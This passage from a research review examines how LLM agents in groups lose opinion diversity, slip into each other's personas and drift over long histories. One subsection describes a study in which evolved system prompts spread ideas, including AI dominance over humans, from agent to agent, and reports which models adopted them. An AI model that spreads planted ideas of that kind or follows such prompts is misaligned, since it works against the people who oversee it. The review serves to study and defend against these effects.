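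The effect was weaker in models that score higher on a general index of ability, but it was present in all thirteen. GPT-5 came close to the people in the original 2006 experiment, although the comparison is rough because those people listened to and downloaded real songs. Human groups usually drifted back toward the songs that people liked independently, but groups of models did so much less reliably. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly reports that removing a belief from a group of agents is harder than preventing it. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) report in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* that groups can even settle on positions their members would not choose alone.

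The position paper *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) takes the opposite view of ability. It reports more than 99.9% agreement among large models and about 90% among small ones, and attributes the large models' agreement to a cascade in which the first decision passes unchanged from one model to the next. Agreement alone can't establish this, since large models might have agreed just as often without reading each other. Hashemi and colleagues included independent groups for comparison, so their evidence on ability is stronger.

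### What a group loses beyond its members' own drift

Studies of actual discussions need the same kind of comparison. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) paired every group with a solo control, in which the same agents wrote the same amount over the same period but read nothing by other agents.

Each discussion had 25 agents, all running on the same small model (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B or Qwen2.5 7B). Each agent had an occupation, such as nurse or accountant, and an assigned opinion on a seven-point scale from −1 (strongly against) to +1 (strongly for). Twelve agents started in favor, twelve against and one neutral. About half were also instructed to favor information that fitted their beliefs. The topics were abortion, climate policy, immigration, and whether politics should move to the left.

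The discussions lasted ten rounds. From the second round on, each agent received its own last statement and those of its neighbors, then wrote a new statement of its position. In one network, every agent read all the others. In the "small-world" network, each agent read about six others, mostly nearby on a ring. In the third, the agents formed two loosely connected communities. Three models, four topics and three random starting populations made 36 combinations. Each was run once solo and once on each network, for 36 solo runs and 108 group runs. Each group started with the same first-round statements as its solo control.

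Another model, Gemma 2 9B, read an opinion from each statement. Its label matched that of a human annotator in 62% of the cases checked and was at most one step away in 92.5%. Fadel and colleagues measure the spread of opinion by the stance variance,

σ² = (1/N) Σ (x_i − x̄)²

where x_i is agent i's opinion, x̄ the average opinion and N the number of agents. The variance is 0 if all agents hold the same opinion and 1 if half are at each extreme. The loss beyond solo is then

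C = σ²(solo) − σ²(group)

with both variances taken in round 10. A positive C means that the group ended with less diversity than the same agents had when writing alone.

| Condition | Variance in round 10 | Average C | Runs with C above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo | 0.324 | – | – |
| Everyone reads everyone | 0.075 | 0.249 | 34 of 36 |
| Two communities | 0.097 | 0.227 | 33 of 36 |
| Small world | 0.165 | 0.159 | 31 of 36 |

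The variance started at 0.573 in every condition. C was positive in 98 of the 108 group runs, so reading one another reduced the agents' diversity. But the solo agents also lost variance, by an average of 0.25 (44%), compared with 0.46 across all groups. Without the solo control, an observer would have attributed the groups' entire loss to conversation, although the agents would have lost more than half of that amount on their own.

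Nearly all of the solo loss occurred between the first and second rounds. Only the first prompt told the agents to match the strength of their wording to their assigned opinion, so part of the drop may come from that instruction. Because both runs used the same prompts apart from the neighbors' statements, C largely removes this effect.

In 53 group runs, every agent that still held an opinion ended on the same side, and in 21 of those all 25 agents finished at the same extreme. Agents that only averaged what they read would have ended near neutral, because the two sides started equal. The average distance from neutral rose from 0.70 to 0.78 in the groups and fell to 0.60 in the solo runs. The experiment shows that reading others caused the extra loss, but not why the groups moved to one side. One side's small early lead may have grown, as happened with the songs, or discussion may have strengthened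 a leaning that all copies of the model shared.

The choice of network made less difference than one might expect. The only clear contrast was between the fully connected and small-world networks, and it disappeared when Fadel and colleagues used the agents' self-declared opinions. Those two networks also differ in how many statements each agent reads, so the contrast is weak evidence about the effect of network structure itself.

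Fadel and colleagues tried three remedies. One had agents form a private view before speaking publicly, another presented both sides' arguments in balanced order and without names, and the third made agents reason from their occupation. Depending on the remedy, groups kept more variance than without it in 65 to 84 of the 108 runs. Variance still halved by the end of most runs, but about one round later, at round 3.6 to 4.0 instead of 2.8. Private views converged no later than before.

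### Would stronger models do the same?

These models had 7 to 8 billion parameters, making them far weaker than the leading models of 2026, and their opinions came from a prompt. An agent told that it is strongly against immigration has no evidence for this view, and the prompt also says it may change its mind. If agents largely lose their assigned opinions when writing alone, that might therefore mean only that small models are bad at staying in character. A stronger model writing alone would probably keep its assigned opinion better.

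The effect on C is harder to guess. Hashemi and colleagues found less herding in more capable models, which suggests a smaller loss. But De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia found that more capable models followed the majority more strongly in an experiment with arbitrary letters, which resemble assigned opinions on a question without a right answer. Stronger models might also keep disagreeing because they recognize that the prompt asks for a realistic debate. The figures of 98 runs and 44% therefore cannot be applied to a channel of current models.

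A group of different models, such as Claude, Gemini and Llama, may also behave differently from 25 copies of one model. In the 1,280 simulations in *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network*, assigning roles to general-purpose models hardly changed the consensus on medical statements, while adding models fine-tuned as specialists more than doubled the shift in consensus. This suggests that assigning roles in a prompt is a poor substitute for using models with different weights. It is still unknown whether a mixed group of strong models would lose more or less diversity than Fadel and colleagues' groups, and testing this would require the same solo control.

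### Ideas that prompt their own spread

A claim can spread further if accepting it includes passing it on. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) give that name to ideas or goals that lead the agents who adopt them to pass them on to others. They first studied a team of six agents working on a shared software project. One agent could only send messages, and its system prompt promoted an idea. The ideas ranged from a love of whales to the dominance of AI over people. To find effective wordings, the researchers had a language model revise the prompts over many generations and kept the versions that spread best. They counted an agent as having adopted the idea only if its memory file clearly advocated it at the end.

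Harmless ideas spread among agents running on nearly all the models tested. The idea of AI dominance spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and a Qwen 3.5 model, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Even ideas that otherwise spread successfully usually failed to do so when they had to pass through one agent to reach the rest. Agents without a task of their own were more susceptible, and a short warning in the system prompt made agents almost immune.

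The second setting was a chain of meetings between pairs of agents. After exchanging messages, both agents lost their conversation history and kept only what they had written to their files. Each agent that had adopted the idea then met new agents, for up to ten steps. In some chains the message kept spreading just as well even as its content changed. One began as a case for AI rights and ended as little more than a promise to treat the next agent as real. Another began with American dominance and ended with the importance of a common type of computer system. Each agent retold the idea in its own words, and the idea became mixed with the agent's standing instructions.

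This drift makes shared origins harder to detect. Two agents at different points in such a chain may hold claims so different that an observer counts them as separate opinions. An observer can also mistake similarity for contagion. Papadopoulos and colleagues evolved messages separately for unrelated ideas, yet talk of consciousness, persistence and resonance recurred in them. Separate runs can't influence each other, so a common cause is more likely, either the models' training or the tendencies of whichever model revised the prompts.

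The researchers selected these messages for their ability to spread, so the experiments show that such spread is possible but don't measure how often it happens in ordinary conversations. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk real but currently limited.

### When five models agree

Suppose that someone asks a yes-or-no question in a shared channel and five models answer yes. Each is right 80% of the time when it answers alone, and yes and no seemed equally likely beforehand. If the models had answered independently, the odds in favor of yes would be

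(0.8 / 0.2)⁵ = 4⁵ = 1,024 to 1

or 99.9%. Now suppose that only the first model worked out an answer and the other four copied it. All five then say yes whenever the first one does. This happens with probability 0.8 if yes is correct and 0.2 if it is not, so the odds are 4 to 1, or 80%. The five votes carry the evidence of one.

Most real cases probably lie in between. If each later model copies the first with probability c and otherwise answers for itself, the odds after five yes votes are

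4 × [(c + 0.8(1 − c)) / (c + 0.2(1 − c))]⁴

| Chance of copying (c) | Odds for yes | Probability of yes | Worth in independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 to 1 | 99.9% | 5 |
| 0.5 | 20 to 1 | 95% | 2.2 |
| 0.9 | 5 to 1 | 84% | 1.2 |
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% | 1 |

A dissenting vote keeps its full weight in this example, because a model that copied would not have dissented. With c = 0.5, four yes votes and a no from one of the later models give yes a probability of only 77%, compared with 98% if the models were independent. In practice, models sometimes also dissent in reaction to what they have read, as the backfiring in Laustsen and colleagues' experiment shows.

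The chance that one model copies another's answer depends on the question. Going by Hussain and Nielbo's results, it should be higher for a date than for a sum that each model can work out. A later model that reads the first one's argument and checks it still adds evidence, but it may not be clear from the log whether it checked.

A model can also copy its peers' opinion while keeping its own. In *POIROT* (2026), agents voted on which component had caused a system to fail. After reading a summary of one another's suspicions, many kept their correct answer and added a component that several peers had named. On one task, 82% of the votes from GPT-OSS 120B named both the component that caused the failure and one that was not at fault. Together, such votes can make a component that is not at fault appear widely suspected, even though no single vote looks like conformity.

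Fadel and colleagues recommend collecting each agent's judgment before it reads the others. This prevents copying, but the judgments still aren't fully independent, because models can share errors before they interact. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine models used as judges was worth about 2.2 independent ones.

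## How roles and personas slip from one speaker to another

A model can adopt another speaker's opinion and still keep its own role in the conversation. Sometimes it loses the role too, as when an agent instructed to book a hotel room starts writing as if it worked for the hotel. The agent may have picked up the other speaker's persona, or it may be falling back on the helpful assistant behavior that developers train into chat models, which could happen whoever it was talking to. When the other speaker is a helpful hotel clerk, these explanations are hard to distinguish because both predict almost the same words.

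### How a context selects a persona

The most explicit account of where a model's persona comes from is one that Anthropic published, by Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*. On this account, a base model learns to write as many different people and fictional characters, and further training favors and refines one of them, the helpful Assistant. Formally, the persona selection model holds that training leaves a probability distribution over possible versions of this character, and that the text of a conversation narrows it further. In symbols,

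P(persona | context) ∝ P(persona) × P(context | persona)

where ∝ means "is proportional to", P(persona) is the probability of a persona before the conversation starts, and P(context | persona) measures how well it fits the text so far. This is the same reasoning that makes a model continue in the style of earlier text, applied to whole characters. It explains, for instance, why a prompt with many examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests can get a model to comply with one more.

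Suppose an agent is playing a buyer and most of its context is a seller's speech. The seller's lines are mainly evidence about the seller if the labels make clear who wrote what, but otherwise they suggest that the next speaker is a seller too. The initial probabilities also favor the Assistant persona, whose manner is much closer to a clerk's than to a customer's.

A made-up example shows how a slip could come late in a conversation. Suppose the instructions make "buyer" 100 times as likely as "helpful clerk", and each exchange, on balance, doubles the odds of the clerk. The clerk's probability is then 14% after four exchanges, 56% after seven and 91% after ten. A slip also makes further slips more likely, because the history then contains a clerk's message under the buyer's name.

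Marks and colleagues do not give the size of any of these effects, so their account is compatible both with contagion and with a return to the Assistant persona. They are unsure how much of a model's behavior it explains.

### Buyers who begin to sell

*Echoing*, a Salesforce study (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025), had pairs of agents negotiate over hotel rooms, cars and industrial supplies. Each agent had its own system prompt with an identity, instructions and a private scoring rule. The hotel customer, for example, was to book a room with a king-size bed and Wi-Fi for at most $150, and gained a point for every dollar saved. The hotel's agent gained points for revenue and for selling extras. The agents could read each other's messages but not each other's instructions or reasoning.

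The researchers tested 22 customer models, counting each reasoning setting as a separate model, against three sellers: GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They ran more than 2,500 conversations across the 66 pairings, with up to twelve turns per agent. They define echoing as an agent abandoning its assigned identity and taking on its partner's. In one hotel conversation, the customer told the hotel's agent, "We look forward to welcoming you to the Business Center Hotel!"

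To find these slips, GPT-4o read each complete conversation with a description of both roles, then identified any agent that had slipped and the message where it happened. Human reviewers who hadn't seen its labels agreed with them 91.1% of the time. The paper reports that 150 conversations were checked, but its percentages match a sample of 90, with 30 from each setting. If the sample was 90, reviewers rejected about 13% of the slips GPT-4o had reported and found slips in about 4% of the conversations where it had reported none. Such errors matter little for a model with a slip rate of 60%, but they could nearly double a rate of 5%.

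The measured rate of echoing also depends on which model is the judge. On another sample, GPT-4o classified 28.0% of conversations as echoing, Claude Haiku 40.9% and GPT-4.1 46.2%. The differences between customer models are therefore more reliable than the exact rates.

| Customer model | Conversations with echoing |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64–73%, depending on the setting |
| GPT-4o | 58% for cars, 25% for hotels, 17% for supplies |
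| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5–13%, depending on the setting |
| GPT-5 | 2–10%, depending on the setting |

Shekkizhar and colleagues report that models slipped at rates from 5% to 70%. Greater ability doesn't explain the lower rates, since the small Llama model slipped far less often than Gemini 2.5 Flash. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

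More reasoning hardly helped. Models that reasoned before answering slipped in 32.8% of conversations, compared with 37.7% for those that didn't, and the rate barely changed between low, medium and high reasoning effort (32.7%, 32.8% and 32.9%). In the reasoning the researchers could read, models seldom checked whether a reply suited their role. Clearer instructions didn't solve the problem either. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept slipping at about the same rate even when the prompt said the customer was not responsible for the hotel's business success.

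The first slip came at turn 7.6 on average. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that the instructions have less influence as the context grows. But most deals closed within ten turns, so turn 7 or 8 is also when someone has to confirm the booking and say thank you, which a clerk would normally do. Several of the published examples occur at exactly this point. One could test the two explanations by adding several turns of small talk before the negotiation and checking whether the slip comes at the same turn or at the same stage of the deal.

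A completed deal ended 93.2% of the conversations, so an operator who counts only completed bookings would miss most slips. But the study can't show how often a slip prevents a deal, because the judge read only the completed conversations.

The researchers did reduce echoing to 9% by requiring each reply to have two fields, one stating the agent's role and the other containing its message, and passing only the message to the partner. That figure covers only the GPT and Claude Sonnet models, because the Gemini models, which included the model that echoed most, could not combine this format with their tools. On the persona selection account, stating the role just before each message should raise the probability of the assigned character.

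### Why the buyer slips more than the seller

In all three settings, buyers accounted for most of the slips. If echoing were simply contagion from the partner, sellers should start to talk like buyers about as often as buyers start to talk like sellers. Shekkizhar and colleagues suspect the imbalance comes from training, in which a model nearly always plays the one who serves and a human plays the customer. In the published example from a fourth setting, a medical consultation, the slip is again in the expected direction, with the patient starting to interpret its own blood sugar readings for the doctor.

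The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the sellers came from only three models, which the researchers chose partly for their low rates of echoing. But one of the three was GPT-4o, and when it was the buyer, 58% of the car negotiations contained a slip. The role therefore probably matters more than the choice of models, although confirming this would require testing each model in both roles.

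Conversations differ in whether the partner's text can explain the slip. In the hotel example, the clerk confirmed a reservation with "You're all set, Mr. Smith!", and the customer replied with nearly the same sentence and the same list of benefits, which is hard to explain without the influence of the clerk's message. But in a negotiation over batteries, the seller said that it had no details of the product, and the buyer, running on OpenAI's o3, answered with a complete sales offer for 100,000 cells at $3.20 each, with delivery in 25 days. The buyer could not have copied this offer from the seller, so it supplied the missing service itself, as an assistant would.

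The customer agents may also have simply mistaken the hotel's clerk for their own client. They had instructions to book a room "on behalf of a human", so they were serving someone from the start, and a partner's messages usually come under the label "user", which in training marks the person the model should help. One customer agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, reasoned that "the user wants me to book a hotel room" and planned to report the details back to the user, apparently taking the clerk for its client. An agent that makes this mistake will sound like hotel staff without having adopted the hotel's role.

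### Three hypotheses and a relabeled history

Luo and Laban (2026) separate several of these causes in *SPASM*. Their software generates conversations between a "client", who has a persona and a problem, and a "responder". They propose three complementary hypotheses for why clients lose their roles.

The first is ambiguous role labels. If both agents receive the same transcript with "user" and "assistant" labels, the labels can be right for only one of them. The other sees its partner's messages under "assistant", where its own should be, much as in a handoff, and continues in the partner's role.

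The second hypothesis is that the slips come from training. Developers reward models for giving help and explanations and rarely train them to be someone who needs help, so a model playing a client tends to go back to talking like an assistant. The third hypothesis is a feedback loop, in which one agent's slip enters the other's context and makes a similar slip more likely, until both talk alike.

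To remedy this, SPASM stores each message with its speaker's actual identity. Before every reply, it relabels the messages as "self" or "partner" from the viewpoint of the agent about to write, without changing their words or order. Luo and Laban compared this with an ordinary shared transcript, using three models in both roles. The table shows how often human annotators found echoing with the ordinary transcript.

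| Client model | Responder: GPT-4o mini | Responder: DeepSeek V3.2 | Responder: Qwen-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 82% | 63% | 57% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 12% | 41% | 24% |
| Qwen-Plus | 9% | 33% | 19% |

With relabeled histories, the annotators found no echoing in any of the nine pairings. According to the paper's text, they read every relabeled conversation, but according to a table caption, they checked only those that a judge model had flagged and so could have missed some slips. The text's account is more plausible, because with the ordinary transcript the annotators found more echoing than the judge did, and they could hardly have done so by reading only the flagged conversations.

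The judge model also flagged echoing in 3% to 24% of the relabeled conversations, where people found none. The Salesforce study used a different judge, but this discrepancy is a reason to doubt small rates measured only by a model, including the 9% that remained with structured replies.

Since the models and prompts were the same in both conditions, neither the training nor a feedback loop was enough to cause the slips in this setup without the confusing labels. The training may still have determined the form the slips took. Luo and Laban had told the responder to talk like an ordinary person, without structured advice or a therapeutic tone. Yet in their example, a client worried about money ended up telling the responder, "You've got this", and offering to be there for it. Copying can't easily explain this, because the client had become more supportive than the responder was allowed to be.

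How often clients slipped depended on both speakers' models. GPT-4o mini clients slipped in 67% of conversations on average, compared with 20% for Qwen-Plus clients. The rate for Qwen-Plus clients also varied by partner, at 33% with DeepSeek and 9% with GPT-4o mini. That difference would not appear if clients returned to their default regardless of partner.

Luo and Laban also measured subtler changes. They asked the client questions such as what motivates it at this stage of its life, before the conversation and again during it, and compared the embeddings of the answers:

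drift = 1 − cos(first answer, later answer)

The cosine is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction, so a drift of 0 means no measurable change. Relabeling lowered drift in most comparisons, by between 0.008 and 0.042, but didn't reliably change DeepSeek's answers about motivation. So a persona can keep changing gradually after obvious role confusion has disappeared.

Mislabeled messages probably did not cause the slips in the Salesforce study. The code for one of its failed remedies finds an agent's own last message under the label "assistant", so each agent probably had its own words labeled correctly. Correct labels were enough in SPASM, but SPASM used different models, told each client that it was a real human, and briefly described that person's background and current concern. The Salesforce prompts could identify the buyer merely as "a customer agent", which might also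 describe someone who works in customer service.

### Personas that fade without a partner

A return to the default should also happen when there is no other agent to imitate. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, tested this with seven models and eight fictional characters, including a vampire and the computer HAL 9000. Each model, in character, answered more than 100 questions fixed in advance, so its answers could not affect later questions. The models drifted out of character, especially when the questions were ordinary requests for recipes or travel plans. Their answers to a personality questionnaire became less like the character's and more like those of the same model without a persona. They also refused harmful requests more often, as the models without a persona did.

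This is the best evidence that a model can lose its persona and revert to its default without contagion from another model. It does not show that this can happen within ten turns, as the slips did in the shorter negotiations.

*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) describes a Discord agent that suddenly lost its persona, "Paul", after a fault removed its system-level instructions. When it answered an ordinary greeting, it treated Paul as somebody else and denied that it could communicate through Discord, even though the conversation still contained plenty of information about Paul. This is a single incident, but it suggests that a model can have a persona in its context without speaking as that persona. An observer who saw only the channel would have had no reason to suspect that the instructions were missing.

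Other researchers have looked for the default inside the models. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen 3.5 9B in the role of a human user. They had it reflect on the same dialogues once as the user and once as the assistant, then took the difference between its average internal activations (the numbers a model computes while processing text) to get a direction that represents "user". As simulated conversations grew longer, the model's activations moved away from this direction, even though the assistant's side followed a recorded conversation and could not react. This kind of drift therefore does not require a feedback loop between two live agents, but the assistant's text may still have contributed, since more of it accumulated with every turn.

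The default Assistant persona can affect even the lines a model writes for someone else. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a human who was flipping a coin to choose between two tasks for the model, a probability problem and a plan to poison a city's water. The model completed the message with the result that led to the probability problem 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Across 50 such messages, the base model gave both results about equal probability. The Assistant's preferences can presumably also affect how a model bargains when it plays a buyer.

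But models don't always return to the Assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) measured how far three models' activations were from their default persona in conversations with simulated users. The models stayed close to it while helping with code or writing, and moved away from it when the user was distressed or pressed them about their own nature. The latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's distance from the default. A partner can change a model's persona without passing on its own, much as a frightened person can make someone else protective. When the researchers pushed the activations far from the default, Llama and Gemma both became mystical and poetic. Unusual personas that recur across models, like the reported "spiral" personas, therefore need not have spread from one model to another.

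### Giving the two explanations different predictions

A helpful seller is a poor partner for testing contagion, because the seller's manner and the Assistant's are so similar. The problem can be stated with embeddings. Let a be a typical message from the agent at the start, b one from its partner, d one from the same model with no persona, and x one from the agent at the end. Then the agent's movement is roughly

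x − a ≈ α(b − a) + δ(d − a)

where α measures the pull of the partner and δ the pull of the default. If b and d are nearly the same, many combinations of α and δ fit equally well, and no number of conversations will separate them. The partner's role has to be unlike an assistant's.

| The buyer talks to | If the partner's persona spreads | If the model returns to its default |
|---|---|---|
| a helpful seller | it starts to sound like a helpful seller | it starts to sound like a helpful seller |
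| a rude, evasive seller | it becomes rude and evasive | it becomes helpful |
| another buyer | it remains a buyer | it starts offering to sell or assist |
| no agent, only preset questions | it remains a buyer | it starts offering to sell or assist |

Parts of this experiment already exist. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), two simulated friends discuss their school day, and a persona drifts even though neither friend is an assistant. The direction of the drift, toward the other friend or toward a helpful chatbot, would decide the matter. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, offer a simple way to measure direction. They give two agents unrelated instructions, such as always being joyful and always replying in French, and use a small program to score how well a reply follows each one. The joyful agent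 has picked up its partner's instruction if it begins to answer in French, but has lost its own if it becomes less joyful and continues in English.

Two further comparisons would test the remaining hypotheses. Running every pairing with both correct and confusing labels would show how much of the effect depends on models mistaking who wrote a message. Replacing the live partner with a partner's recorded messages would break the feedback loop while keeping the same kind of text in the context. Each model should also play both roles, so that a difference between buyers and sellers can't be due to which model played which role.

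Until someone runs such an experiment, the direction of a change is the best clue in an existing log. If a bot with a pirate persona gradually turns polite and helpful while talking with Claude, it may have picked this up from Claude, but it would probably have drifted back to its default style in much the same way while answering a list of recipe questions. If Claude starts talking like the pirate, a return to its own default style can't be the reason.

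## How a long history shapes every later reply

When a model playing a buyer slips into the seller's role, the slip stays in the history and can affect every later reply. The same is true of a joke, a refusal or a misspelled name. An old message affects replies directly for as long as the software keeps sending it to the model. It also affects them indirectly through the earlier replies, summaries, notes in a memory file and habits of the people present that it has influenced, and this can continue long after the message has dropped out of the context.

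A researcher can separate an old message's direct and indirect effects on the latest reply by deleting the message. Regenerating only the latest reply, with the messages in between unchanged, shows the direct effect. Regenerating all the later messages shows the total effect, and the difference between the two is the indirect effect. The second step never fully works in a channel that includes people, because they remember the first version.

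### How a nickname becomes permanent

Suppose that a bot misreads a message and addresses a member called Sam as "the Admiral". The software sends each bot the 400 most recent messages. Assume that each visible use of the nickname adds 0.3 percentage points to the chance that the next message contains it. Every use stays visible for 400 messages, so on average it leads to

R = 400 × 0.003 = 1.2

further uses before it disappears. If R were below 1, the nickname would always die out. At 1.2 it may still die out early, while there are only a few uses, or it may spread. If the number of further uses follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare events, the probability q of dying out satisfies

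q = e^(R(q − 1))

which gives q ≈ 0.69. On 100 servers with the same bots, prompts and members, the nickname would catch on at about 31. By then the original mistake is no longer in any bot's context. A visitor to one of these servers might conclude that the bots are fond of nicknames, and a visitor to one of the other 69 would have no reason to think so.

A stored note can sustain a nickname that would otherwise die out. Suppose R is only 0.8, but every bot's context includes a note with Sam's nickname, which by itself puts the name into 1% of messages. In the long run, the share u of messages with the nickname satisfies u = 0.01 + 0.8u, so u = 0.05. Four-fifths of these uses come from earlier uses in the channel. If the note were deleted, the nickname would gradually die out.

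*Before Bringing It Up* (2026) reports something similar in interviews with people who use AI companions. One participant had given a character a green agate watch, and the AI kept making a big deal of it. In another participant's story, about two years passed and a student's grades improved, but the AI went back to treating the character as a weak student.

People also carry conventions forward. Manifund's page on Act I lists an occasion when Janus and ampdot settled a personal dispute by writing "<ooc>" (for "out of context"), a device they had first developed to steer Claude. Clearing every bot's history would not have removed this convention from the server, because people were using it too.

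To check whether a trait began by accident, a researcher can restart the conversation from a point before it appeared. In the Discord framework from Anima Labs, starting a thread from an earlier message creates an alternative continuation. If the nickname "the Admiral" rarely reappears across many such threads, it came more from chance events in the original conversation than from the bots' own tendencies.

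### Drift on a model's own history

The following sum separates drift, which needs no other model, from contagion:

total change = (own history − fresh context) + (shared history − own history)

Each term is the model's average on some measure, such as how often it gives a certain answer. The first difference is drift, and the second is the effect of the other speakers. Measuring the second requires a run in which the only replies the model reads are its own, like the solo control in Fadel and colleagues' discussions.

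Tian measured the first difference in nine models, using conversations in which each model had written all the replies. At the fifth turn, Tian branched off and asked for coin flips, random digits, random integers and ten-digit strings. When asked for a random digit, Gemma 3 27B answered 3 in 94% of cases in a fresh context, but 7 in 77% of cases after its own conversation. Claude Haiku 5.5's random integers narrowed to 37.

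Tian tested whether such answers would make a genuine model look like an impostor. The threshold used for the number questions wrongly flags about 5% of sessions in fresh contexts. In sessions with a history, it flagged Gemma every time, Haiku in 34% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 28%. A more general test, which checks whether two sets of replies come from the same distribution, rejected each of the nine genuine models in 55% to 100% of repetitions, compared with 1% to 11% when both sets came from fresh contexts.

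The number questions also show that drift and contagion can affect different behaviors. After a handoff, a model's style moved toward the earlier author's, but its random numbers did not become harder to distinguish from that author's. Gemma's change from 3 to 7 therefore needs an explanation other than imitation, and Tian doesn't offer one.

A second approach to the same question is to edit what a model wrote earlier, as Li, Li and colleagues (2026) did in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*. A simulated user gave five models the instructions for a task piece by piece. The researchers then replaced all of a model's replies except the last with "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages as they were, and had the model write its final answer again. Over 2,973 conversations, the average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1.

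This small average combines large effects in both directions. On tasks with a right or wrong result, the edit turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. It helped most on tasks that required calling software functions (+0.223) and hurt performance on coding tasks (−0.133), perhaps because the deleted replies contained usable code. Some answers would have changed in any rerun, but in 40 conversations that had gone badly for Qwen3 14B, rerunning with the edited history scored 0.358 higher than rerunning with the original.

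Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time and regenerated all the later ones, which measures the total effect of that reply. In 63.7% of 237 conversations that had gone badly, at least one replacement improved the result. That figure overstates how often replacements help, because each conversation had about six attempts and improvements due to chance also counted. Compared with unedited reruns of the 40 Qwen conversations, 57 of 219 replacements improved the result, 35 worsened it and 127 made no difference.

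A reply's distance from the end of the conversation had almost no correlation with its effect (−0.005), so a message in a conversation of this length does not lose influence just by getting older. Six replies are too few to show what happens to a message 300 places back in a Discord channel.

A model's own history can also keep it in a loop. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) looked at cases where two small models had returned to an earlier draft while trying to write a text of an exact length. Deleting the older drafts and feedback, while keeping the current draft and its feedback, raised the next attempt's chance of breaking out of the loop by 42 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 49 points for GLM-4 9B. Deletion was much less reliable at getting the models to the required length, and in a wider set of tasks its effect on the escape rate ranged from −61 to +36 points.

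### Long coding sessions

*CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of persona drift in long working sessions. People donated 57 real sessions with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. For the main comparison, the researchers took one Claude Code session with 1,242 user turns and 9,643 agent steps, such as tool calls, and copied the conversation at twelve points. They gave the copies to 23 models and asked each five questions, including "What's your favorite programming language and why?" They discarded the copy after each answer so that no question could influence the next.

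As a control, each model answered the same questions after meaningless filler text with the same length and turn structure as the real session. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated every answer from 0 to 3, where 3 meant the answer was reserved in the way of a trained assistant, which typically denies having preferences. The drift gap is the score after filler minus the score after the real session.

| Model | After filler | After the coding session | Drift gap |
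|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2.38 | 1.73 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.47 | 2.00 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o | 2.95 | 2.57 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |
| Command R7B | 2.35 | 2.50 | −0.15 |

The gap was at least 0.30 for 17 of the 23 models. On simple factual questions, such as the capital of France, it was zero for 21 of the 22 models tested. A gap near zero can mean that a model stayed reserved, as Llama did, or that it already talked freely about its preferences after the filler, as Opus 4.1 did.

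For most of these models, the gap mixes drift with contagion, because all 23 read a session that Claude had written. GPT-4.1 may have become more personal because it read Claude's writing, or because any long coding session has that effect. Further tests on Claude Sonnet 5 only slightly help to separate these explanations. Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects shifted its answers about as much as the real one, so the particular course of events hardly mattered, but coding agents had written those sessions too. Claude Code sessions caused roughly twice as much drift as Codex sessions, which suggests that the author matters, although the donors and their projects also differed.

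The drift was already there at the first checkpoint and declined slightly afterward, rather than building up over thousands of steps. Most tests gave the model only about 30,000 characters of a session, which could have hidden a slow build-up, but none appeared in a rerun with complete histories either.

The drift also persisted when the software compacted a session, replacing older messages with a summary. Over 169 compactions, the gap changed by only −0.03 on average. This is weak evidence that the summaries carried the influence of the deleted messages. If an unrelated session can shift the answers just as much, whatever text remained after compaction may have been enough to sustain the drift.

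The size of the gap depends heavily on which model does the rating. For Claude Sonnet 5 across all 57 sessions, the average gap ranged from −0.12 with a GPT judge to +0.17 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The judges agreed better on which models drift more. Ding and colleagues added newer models in September 2026 and found a gap of 1.20 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.01 for GPT-6, so this kind of drift still occurs in newer models, but not in all of them.

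A short recent exchange can outweigh a long history. Inserting a reminder that the model is an AI without preferences, followed by a small formatting exercise, raised Sonnet 5's average from 1.54 to 2.91. An exchange of the same form about converting units raised it to 2.00, so part of the effect came from the interruption.

### When another model wrote the history

Studies that change the model partway through measure the second difference in the sum, because they compare a model continuing another model's history with the same model continuing its own. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) tested handovers among nine models, with the switch made only for the last turn. The models answered ten questions in a row about a passage in one test and had to meet formatting requirements that accumulated over three turns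 in the other.

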